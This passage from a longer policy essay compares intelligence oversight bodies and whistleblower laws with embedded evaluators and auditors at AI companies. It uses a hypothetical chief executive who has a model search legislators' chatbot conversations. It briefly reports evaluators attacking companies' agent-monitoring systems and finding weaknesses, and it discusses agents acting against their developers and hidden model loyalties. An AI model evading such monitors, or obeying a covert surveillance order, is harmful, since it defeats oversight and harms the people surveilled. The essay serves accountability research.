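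If the scheme worked, Cole would never submit an honest request to spy on his critics, and the company might report that its reviewer had approved every request that year. That approval rate would be no more informative than the FISA court's 99.97%. The company's directors would learn more from the number of requests that staff changed or withdrew, and from audits of a random sample against the logs. They would also need to know whether the company's systems would run an unapproved search. If so, Cole could bypass the reviewer, as the Bush administration bypassed the FISA court in 2001.

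## Outside inspectors with a desk inside

A judge who approves surveillance sees only what the applicant submits, but an inspector who can enter the building and open any file can compare the application with what the agency does. Some democracies have given outside experts a permanent right to do this. In autumn 2026, Anthropic began offering outside evaluators similar access, though by invitation.

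### The privacy board in Washington

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Congress created it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and made it an independent agency in 2007. The president appoints its five members for six-year terms with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may come from the same party. They hold security clearances, choose which programmes to examine, read the agencies' records and question agency staff. They can recommend changes but not order them.

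The board published its two best-known reports in 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures. The first covered the NSA's collection of telephone records. Three of the five members concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. Officials had defended the programme as protection against terrorism, but the board, which had seen classified evidence, could not find a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. FISA judges had approved the programme for more than seven years, but their job was to decide whether it was lawful, so they had little reason to test whether it worked.

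In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection and left the records with the telephone companies. The same law set up the panel of advocates who can argue before the FISA court, as the board had also recommended. A review group that President Barack Obama appointed had already proposed similar changes, and a federal appeals court had ruled the programme unlawful a month before Congress acted.

In its second, less critical report, the board found the core of Section 702 lawful and valuable, but thought that some parts, including searches for Americans' messages, came close to being unconstitutional. On its advice, the NSA and the CIA tightened their rules on recording the reasons for such searches. Two members wanted the searches to require court approval, an idea Congress was still debating in 2026.

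In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving one member. Without a quorum of three, the board cannot open new investigations or issue reports in its own name, although its staff can continue some existing work. Two of the dismissed members sued. Judge Reggie Walton, who had handled the NSA's telephone-records violations in 2009, ruled for them, but an appeals court suspended his order. Since the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision on independent agencies, anyone who joins the board can expect to stay only as long as the president wants.

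### Australia's inspector

Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security has a stronger position. The office dates from 1987, and most of its work is routine inspection. Its staff don't wait for a complaint before reading samples of the agencies' files, such as warrants and the records of how officers carried them out. The inspector can also open a formal inquiry, and the prime minister can ask for one.

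During an inquiry, the inspector may enter any of an agency's premises at any reasonable time. The inspector must tell the agency's head first but does not need consent. The inspector can also demand documents and question people under oath, and refusing to answer is a crime. The government can remove the inspector early only on narrow grounds such as misbehaviour or incapacity.

The inspector cannot stop an operation. The public learns only part of what the office finds, because the prime minister may remove sensitive passages from its annual report before Parliament receives it. But the leader of the opposition gets the full report and must keep the removed passages secret, so at least one political rival knows what the prime minister removed.

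Even an inspector with full legal powers needs enough staff to use them. In 2017 an official review recommended increasing the office's staff to about 50, because the agencies and their powers had grown much faster than the office had.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with nearly the same access to a company's staff, systems and records as an employee. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company admit a team of them, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. His precedent was banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

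Amodei's main purpose was to let AI companies slow down together, which they are unlikely to do unless each can verify that the others have too. But he also gave a reason that applies to any kind of oversight. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but in his words, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

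The first team came from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR's staff had begun to receive employee-like access by 15 October and would publish the results of their risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six of them got company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information.

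Anthropic also named SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists Accenture's tasks as attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether the models behave as intended and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

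### What METR could see and publish

METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had not provided meaningful oversight. It described that work as informal pilots and research collaborations under confidentiality agreements.

METR's access grew quickly in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. In March a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses.

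METR also disagreed with its host in public. In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) said it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion.

Some of these reviews depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document, under terms that let the company veto publication. They reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms for later work.

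The deepest assessment so far began before Amodei's announcement and ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

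Readers could check little of this. Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster, which is plausible given the subject. The terms allowed METR to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

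METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, so it could see what the company had left out of the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

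The public wording was more reassuring than the private figures, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outsiders with only the published documents could not have compared the public wording with the private figures.

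### OpenAI and the White House accord

OpenAI has given outsiders access for narrower projects. After the Hugging Face investigation, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found new weaknesses, according to a summary METR published in October. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan. In June, OpenAI had already proposed compulsory outside assessments of internal use.

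OpenAI and the other five companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. According to Stan, they are supposed to announce a timetable for the accord's technical controls by the same date. Each company should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, which is weaker than promising to hold one.

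A company can meet the deadline for hiring an auditor without the auditor learning much. It could sign a contract on 31 December with a firm that tests its public models and never sees an internal log. The accord carries no penalties. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, along with risk assessments, compulsory audits and limits on the speed of development.

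The table puts the five questions to the two government inspectors and the two arrangements at AI companies.

| | US privacy board | Australian inspector | METR at Anthropic | Auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | The board | The inspector or the government | Anthropic, by inviting METR | The company, by hiring an auditor |
| What does it see without permission? | Agencies' records | Agencies' records and premises | Nothing by law; employee-like access by agreement | Nothing by law |
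| Who can remove it? | The president | The government, on narrow grounds | Anthropic | The company |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who hears its findings? | President, Congress and public | Ministers and, in part, Parliament | Anthropic and, after redactions, the public | The company's board committee |

None of these inspectors can stop anything, so their value depends on what they can see and whom they can tell. METR is better able to reach the public than the Australian inspector, who reports mainly to the government. But the inspector can legally examine the agencies without their consent.

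### The company can end the access

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, partly because METR's staff know Anthropic can ask them to leave. Bank supervisors work for the government, and banks cannot opt out of supervision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the evaluators' access as permanent, but no law requires it to be.

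A defender of the arrangement could reply that removing METR would hurt Anthropic considerably. Its chief executive has said publicly that outside evaluators are necessary, and the company has signed an accord that calls for one. Journalists and investors would ask why METR had left.

That might well deter the company from expelling evaluators over an unwelcome forecast. But the president dismissed the privacy board's members even though that was public too. A leader with something serious to hide might prefer a week of bad press to being found out. He could also keep the evaluators and quietly reduce what they see, for example by moving a sensitive project to a system they can't access.

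A contract could make both moves harder. It could run for a fixed term, allow early termination only for stated reasons such as a leak, and require the company to notify its board and the public when it restricts access. The company would have some legitimate reasons to want an exit. For example, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believed the attackers had obtained nothing sensitive.

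### The company may pay

Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic has said pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also set up a joint business group in December 2025 to help large firms adopt Claude, so a harsh evaluation could hurt sales for both.

Financial auditing had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for other services, including consulting. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a public body to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, which suggests that this arrangement is tolerable if somebody else polices the auditors, but nobody yet polices the auditors of AI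 companies.

METR refuses payment for its assessments, but it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. Gyges considers the tokens a form of payment, since they are the companies' main product and METR would otherwise have to buy them. However, METR used the tokens from its latest Anthropic assessment mostly to analyse data. By August 2026 it had also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could probably do without a company's favour.

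Gyges also objects to some of METR's donors. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation's main funders have invested in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had financed at the research organisation RAND. Gyges concedes there is no proof that anyone meant this money for METR. But an audit firm with similar ties would at least have to examine them before accepting a client.

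### Evaluators may come to share the company's outlook

People who work beside a company's staff for months may start to see things the way the staff do. METR has said that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The field is small, and people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often studied or worked with the people who build them.

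Bank supervision, the precedent Amodei cites, shows that this danger is real. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. Staff told him that examiners deferred too readily to the banks, and one said they had seen this deference set in within three weeks of starting the job. In 2012 the New York Fed fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner who had concluded that Goldman Sachs lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors had pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

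Those examiners had legal authority and government salaries, but these were not enough to prevent deference. Regulators now rotate the leaders of their examination teams, and senior examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they supervised.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in May and November, which is some evidence that it hasn't become too friendly with the company. But those disputes were about forecasts and the strength of arguments, which the company's own researchers also disagree about. An inspector who eats lunch with the chief executive's staff and needs the company's cooperation for the next project would find it much harder to accuse him of spying.

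Gyges' complaint about staff numbers may matter more than the concern about friendship. METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands. Six evaluators can study one or two questions well, but they cannot monitor a company with around 30,000 AI agents working at any moment.

### Their job is to assess models

METR's published work at Anthropic concerns how fast the models are improving, whether they might pursue goals of their own and whether the company could catch them if they did. Cole, the imaginary chief executive who has a model search legislators' chatbot conversations, might pass all of these assessments because his model does what he tells it to do.

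The evaluators' remit could stretch to cover a company's leader. Amodei wants evaluators to verify that a company keeps its commitments and to report incidents. Anthropic expects them to track its decisions about deploying models and to speak directly to employees. If a company promised not to search customers' conversations for political purposes, evaluators could treat a breach as an incident. But evaluators who plan their time around loss of control probably won't look for one.

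A wider remit would also have drawbacks. Executives might share less with evaluators they saw as detectives, which could weaken the assessments of dangerous models. One solution is to use two teams, since someone who can judge whether a model is likely to sabotage its training may have no experience of investigating a senior manager. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators need skill and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

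### What deeper assurance would require

The most detailed plan for stronger audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), appeared before Anthropic's promise. It defines an audit as rigorous verification by a third party of a company's claims about safety and security, based on deep access to private information. Some of the paper's several dozen authors work at METR and other organisations that might carry out such audits, so they have a stake in the idea as well as experience of it.

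The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which was the best existing practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the second, they need more access to private information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, the top two levels are technically and organisationally impossible for now.

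METR's work at Anthropic has since moved towards the second level. Catching Cole would require something closer to the fourth, because he would be trying to deceive the auditors. After an earlier review of Anthropic in 2025, METR's reviewers admitted that they had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that their methods would not work against a developer determined to game the process.

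Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its computing power and makes decisions, and to interview its staff. They also want audits to cover internal deployment, and audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. Expiry would suit AI companies, where a report on July's models may be out of date by September. To keep auditors independent, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. A separate body would accredit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

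Two parts of the plan would need to change for an investigation of a leader. The plan would let companies correct factual errors, and it would send full reports to executives as well as directors. Both are fair in an ordinary audit, but if the report concerned Cole, they would give him early warning and time to hide evidence. Such a report should go first to directors who do not depend on him.

### What an evaluator would have to see to notice Cole

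An embedded evaluator with only an ordinary employee's access would learn little about Cole, because ordinary employees cannot read the chief executive's requests to a model. The evaluator would need to see things that most staff cannot.

The evaluator would first need a complete list of the people who can search customers' conversations, use a helpful-only model or exempt a project from monitoring. The list should include assistants and engineers who act for executives, since Cole is unlikely to type the request himself. The evaluator would then need records of what those people did, taken directly from the company's systems. If Cole's staff prepared the extract, they could leave out the relevant week. The data OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators did not include the agents' first messages.

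An evaluator is more likely to find a search like Cole's by sampling the tasks that executives and their offices ordered than by sampling all tasks. Suppose the company's agents carry out four million tasks in a week, and 40 of them are part of Cole's search. An evaluator who reads 1,000 tasks at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 40. If executives and their offices ordered 2,000 of the tasks, including all 40 of Cole's, an evaluator who reads 100 of those 2,000 at random has about an 87% chance.

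Cole could avoid this by asking an engineer in another department to run the search. The evaluator should therefore also sample tasks by the data they opened. Any task that selected customers by name, employer or political office would deserve a look, whoever ordered it. The instruction and the list of accounts would usually be enough to show that something was wrong, so the evaluator would not normally have to read the conversations and intrude on the same customers again.

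To detect a secret loyalty, the evaluator would need records of unusual training runs and of who requested them. Even a disguised project has to use computing power, so the evaluator could check whether the company's research managers can explain every project in its records of computing use.

Evaluators could also test the company's defences without waiting for a real case. METR has already spent weeks trying to get past the monitors that watch for disobedient agents. With the board's permission, it could use a senior employee's account to ask an obedient agent which of a set of invented customers had criticised the company. If this set off no alarm, or one that reached only people who work for Cole, the directors would know that a real search could happen without their knowledge.

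Finally, the evaluator would need someone to take the evidence to. Under METR's current terms, Anthropic can redact private information from a report, and METR can disclose that Anthropic did so. A similar rule at Cole's company would let the public learn that something important was missing, but not that he had searched legislators' conversations. The company could adopt the Australian rule and send an unredacted copy to someone who has no reason to protect him, such as an independent trustee or a state attorney general.

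## Whistleblowers and leaks

Cole, the imaginary chief executive, ordered a search of legislators' chatbot conversations. An inspector who samples the company's logs could miss it, but the engineer who ran the search knows about it. She is a whistleblower in the strict sense if she reports it through an authorised channel, such as a state attorney general, and a leaker if she tells a journalist without permission.

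News reports often use "whistleblower" both for people who report wrongdoing through official channels and for people who leak to the press, but the law treats the two very differently. Congress encourages intelligence officers to take evidence of wrongdoing to an inspector general, even if it is classified. An officer who gives classified evidence to a reporter instead may go to prison.

### The 1998 law on intelligence whistleblowers

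The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes the intelligence agencies. In the 1990s the executive branch maintained that their staff needed permission to give Congress classified information. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence found no legal basis for this position in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), its report on the bill that became law that year. The committee also warned that fear of reprisal might be keeping information from congressional committees.

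The law lets employees and contractors report an "urgent concern". DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, explains that this can be a serious abuse, breach of law or other flagrant problem in an intelligence activity, but not a disagreement about policy. It can also be a false statement to Congress, or a reprisal against someone who reported such a concern.

A CIA officer who learns that her unit has lied to Congress can take a complaint to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the director, who has seven days to forward it to the two intelligence committees with any comments. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, she can go to the committees herself, but she must first notify the director through the inspector general and follow the director's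 instructions for protecting secrets.

The director therefore learns of the complaint before Congress does. A director with a conflict of interest is supposed to let the Director of National Intelligence forward the complaint, but that same director decides whether there is a conflict.

Despite its name, the 1998 law contained no specific protection against reprisals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Whistleblower Protection Laws* says the law gives staff a right to be free from retaliation, but DeVine's history shows that this protection mostly came later. In 2012, President Obama issued a directive prohibiting reprisals against intelligence employees who used authorised channels, and Congress passed similar rules into law in 2014.

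These rules are still weaker than they sound. Under the directive, an agency head must consider an inspector's finding of reprisal but can reject the inspector's recommendation. Employees who lose their security clearance, and with it their career, cannot challenge the decision in court. A reprisal claim also fails if the agency shows that it would probably have taken the same action anyway.

### Thomas Drake

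Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, used several of the authorised channels. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he told his superiors, the agency's inspector general and congressional investigators that the NSA was spending heavily on a failing data system called Trailblazer. The agency had rejected a cheaper system with better privacy protections. He also objected to surveillance without warrants.

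In 2002 three former NSA employees and a congressional aide complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general, and Drake became an important source for the investigation. The inspector general's 2004 report supported much of their criticism but was classified. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer after spending more than a billion dollars on it.

Drake then began talking to a reporter at the Baltimore Sun. He has always said that he gave her nothing classified. FBI agents searched his home in 2007, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. He faced up to 35 years in prison. Days before the trial in June 2011, prosecutors dropped all ten charges, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a computer. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation and community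 service, and rebuked the government for taking more than two years after the search to charge him.

Although the government did not prosecute Drake for complaining to the inspector general, his cooperation may have helped investigators find him. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had passed whistleblowers' identities to the Justice Department and destroyed records that could have helped Drake's defence. Even if Crane is wrong, anyone at the NSA who followed the case could see that years of authorised complaints had produced a secret report and Drake had lost his career.

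### Edward Snowden

Edward Snowden cited Drake's case as a reason for going to the press. In June 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents, including the order that let the agency collect Americans' telephone records. Prosecutors charged him with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. He was already abroad by then and later settled in Russia.

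Snowden says he raised concerns with more than ten colleagues and superiors before leaking documents. The NSA said it could find only one relevant email, in which he asked its lawyers whether presidential orders could override statutes. The email contained no complaint about surveillance.

Snowden's critics argue that he could lawfully have gone to an inspector general or the intelligence committees. The 1998 procedure did cover employees of contractors, including his employer, Booz Allen Hamilton. But he was largely right that nothing protected him from losing his job if he used it. DeVine notes that Obama's 2012 directive did not mention contractors, and that Congress gave them specific protection only in January 2018.

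A protected complaint would probably not have ended the telephone records programme, because the FISA court had approved it and the committees had known about it for years. George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that his office might have explained Snowden's "misperceptions" to him. An authorised channel works best when the overseers don't know about a problem and would object if they did. In this case, most of them knew about the programme and had accepted it, and Congress ended it only after the leak.

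### The Ukraine complaint

The best-known use of the intelligence whistleblower procedure began on 12 August 2019. An intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, that President Trump had used a telephone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The officer had learned about the call from other officials.

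Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent, and on 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence. Maguire had seven days to forward it to Congress. Instead, his office consulted the White House and the Justice Department. White House lawyers said that executive privilege protected much of the complaint. The Justice Department advised that Maguire did not have to forward it because it was not an "urgent concern", since the president was not a member of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity.

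On this reading, officers could not use the procedure against the most powerful person they might want to report. But a separate provision required Atkinson to tell the committees when he and Maguire could not settle a dispute. He did so on 9 September, without revealing the complaint's contents. The committees demanded the complaint, and reporters uncovered much of the story. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, about three weeks late. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him.

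The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson could go to Congress directly. Trump later removed him, and Trump's supporters spread a name they believed was the complainant's. The law usually forbids inspectors general from revealing a whistleblower's identity, but it does not stop politicians or journalists from doing so. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It has also allowed the intelligence community's inspector general to accept complaints about matters outside the Director of National Intelligence's responsibility.

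### Why governments tolerate some leaks

American officials condemn leaks constantly but seldom prosecute them. When the law professor David Pozen published *The Leaky Leviathan* in 2013, the government had brought only about a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in its history. The usual explanation is that leakers are hard to identify and that trials risk exposing more secrets. Pozen accepts this but argues that governments also tolerate leaks because they benefit from them.

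Senior officials often give reporters secret information to test a policy or win support for it. Pozen calls these authorised disclosures "plants". If the press received only plants, readers would learn to treat every anonymous story as propaganda, so some unauthorised leaks have to go unpunished for the plants to stay believable. Leaks also reassure Congress and the public that they will eventually hear about serious abuses, which reduces the pressure for stricter limits on secrecy.

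Prosecutions have become more common since Pozen wrote, partly because digital records make leakers easier to trace. This suggests that the difficulty of catching leakers did more to keep prosecutions rare than his theory implies. But the theory helps explain why senior officials who disclose secrets often fare better than junior ones. It also suggests that leaks are an unreliable check on leaders, because leaders are most willing to tolerate the leaks that help them.

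Leaks can do harm. In May 2012 the Associated Press reported that the CIA had foiled a plot by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen to bomb an airliner. Officials said the disclosure cut short an operation in which an informant had infiltrated the group. A former FBI bomb technician went to prison for the leak. But some of the damage may have come from the White House. John Brennan, then its counterterrorism adviser, told former officials that the United States had "inside control" of the plot, and reports about the informant followed.

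Leakers also choose what to reveal without anyone checking their judgement. The House intelligence committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. His supporters dispute this number, and the evidence of the damage he caused is largely classified. In 2023 prosecutors charged Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, with posting secret assessments of the war in Ukraine for friends in an online chat group. He exposed no wrongdoing and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

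Some of the most important investigations of intelligence agencies would not have happened without unauthorised disclosures, such as the burglary that exposed COINTELPRO. The strongest argument for good authorised channels is that they give people with evidence of wrongdoing an alternative to publishing it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after press coverage. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, although he had signed company documents containing similar terms.

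That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal.

### Whistleblower laws for AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to protect AI company employees who report safety risks. It covers reports that a company's activities pose a "catastrophic" danger or that the company has broken SB 53. According to Sayidali and colleagues, a danger is catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

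SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards. Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. They can sue over a reprisal, and once they show that their report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. An intelligence agency can make the same defense with much weaker evidence.

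The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This exception would be useful in Cole's case, although his searches wouldn't meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

Most other states protect private employees only when they report a breach of the law. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as an exception, because its general whistleblower law also covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

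The European Union has broader rules. Its whistleblower directive protects workers, contractors and some others who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. It sometimes protects them if they go public, for example after reporting to a regulator that did not act in time. But it would be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer.

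The United States has no comparable federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not enacted them when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. The proposal would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law had been broken. It would also bar contracts that force such disputes into private arbitration.

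Other bills could weaken the protection employees already have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Either draft could remove the protection in SB 53's whistleblower rules unless Congress exempted those rules or replaced them.

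| | US intelligence staff | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Grassley's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected? | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Workers, contractors and some others | Employees and, in the defence-bill version, contractors |
| What can they report? | Illegality, abuse of authority, serious waste, public danger | Catastrophic danger or breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Substantial and specific danger, or illegality |
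| Whom can they tell? | Superiors, inspectors general, intelligence committees | Managers, authorised colleagues, state attorney general, federal authorities | Employer, regulators and sometimes the public | Employer and government |
| Can they sue over a reprisal? | Generally no | Yes | Yes, under national laws | Yes |

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation, and Jasmine Wang had managed safety programmes.

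OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several clear violations of its policies. But it did not disclose its specific reasons for the firings (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

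Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. According to Koch, Balesni said the company had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

Wang said the reason she was given concerned an executive's email. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed access, she asked for it to be removed, but the IT department did not act. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

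The letter was addressed to three groups responsible for safety at OpenAI, including its Safety and Security Committee. The researchers denied leaking information to the press about the design of OpenAI's newest models. They also said that the company's policies for the Hugging Face investigation were "being developed in real time", and that Balesni had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

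OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). The company suspected them of giving an outside expert information about model designs, which they deny. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) notes that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had some reason to worry about its secrets.

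Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many people use them for ordinary conversations. But they prevent the researchers from proving what they said. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a genuine rule about confidential information and enforce it most strictly against people whose outside contacts it dislikes.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked him to tell them by 13 November what the three had disclosed and to whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to their letter, two employees told executives before the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could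 ship on time.

The lawmakers called the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", but SB 53 might not protect them even if their account is accurate. They describe working with outside experts as part of their jobs, and the law does not protect reports to METR or Redwood Research. This is a serious gap, because evaluators with employee-like access need staff to speak to them frankly. Without clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, employees learn the limits only when someone is fired. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out such rules.

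In another disputed case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation. An employee who wants to warn the public without a legal dispute can resign instead. One Anthropic researcher's resignation in 2026 was the main reason for talks on a bipartisan Senate safety bill, according to sources cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

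### What Cole's engineer could safely report

Suppose Ms Park is the engineer who ran Cole's search. SB 53 would not protect her, because spying on a few legislators is not a catastrophe and her job does not involve critical safety risks. Her best protection is an older California law that covers any employee who reports something they reasonably believe is illegal. She could argue that the search broke the company's privacy policy and so deceived its customers, which consumer law forbids. Her argument would be weaker if Cole had already rewritten the policy to allow searches "to improve our services".

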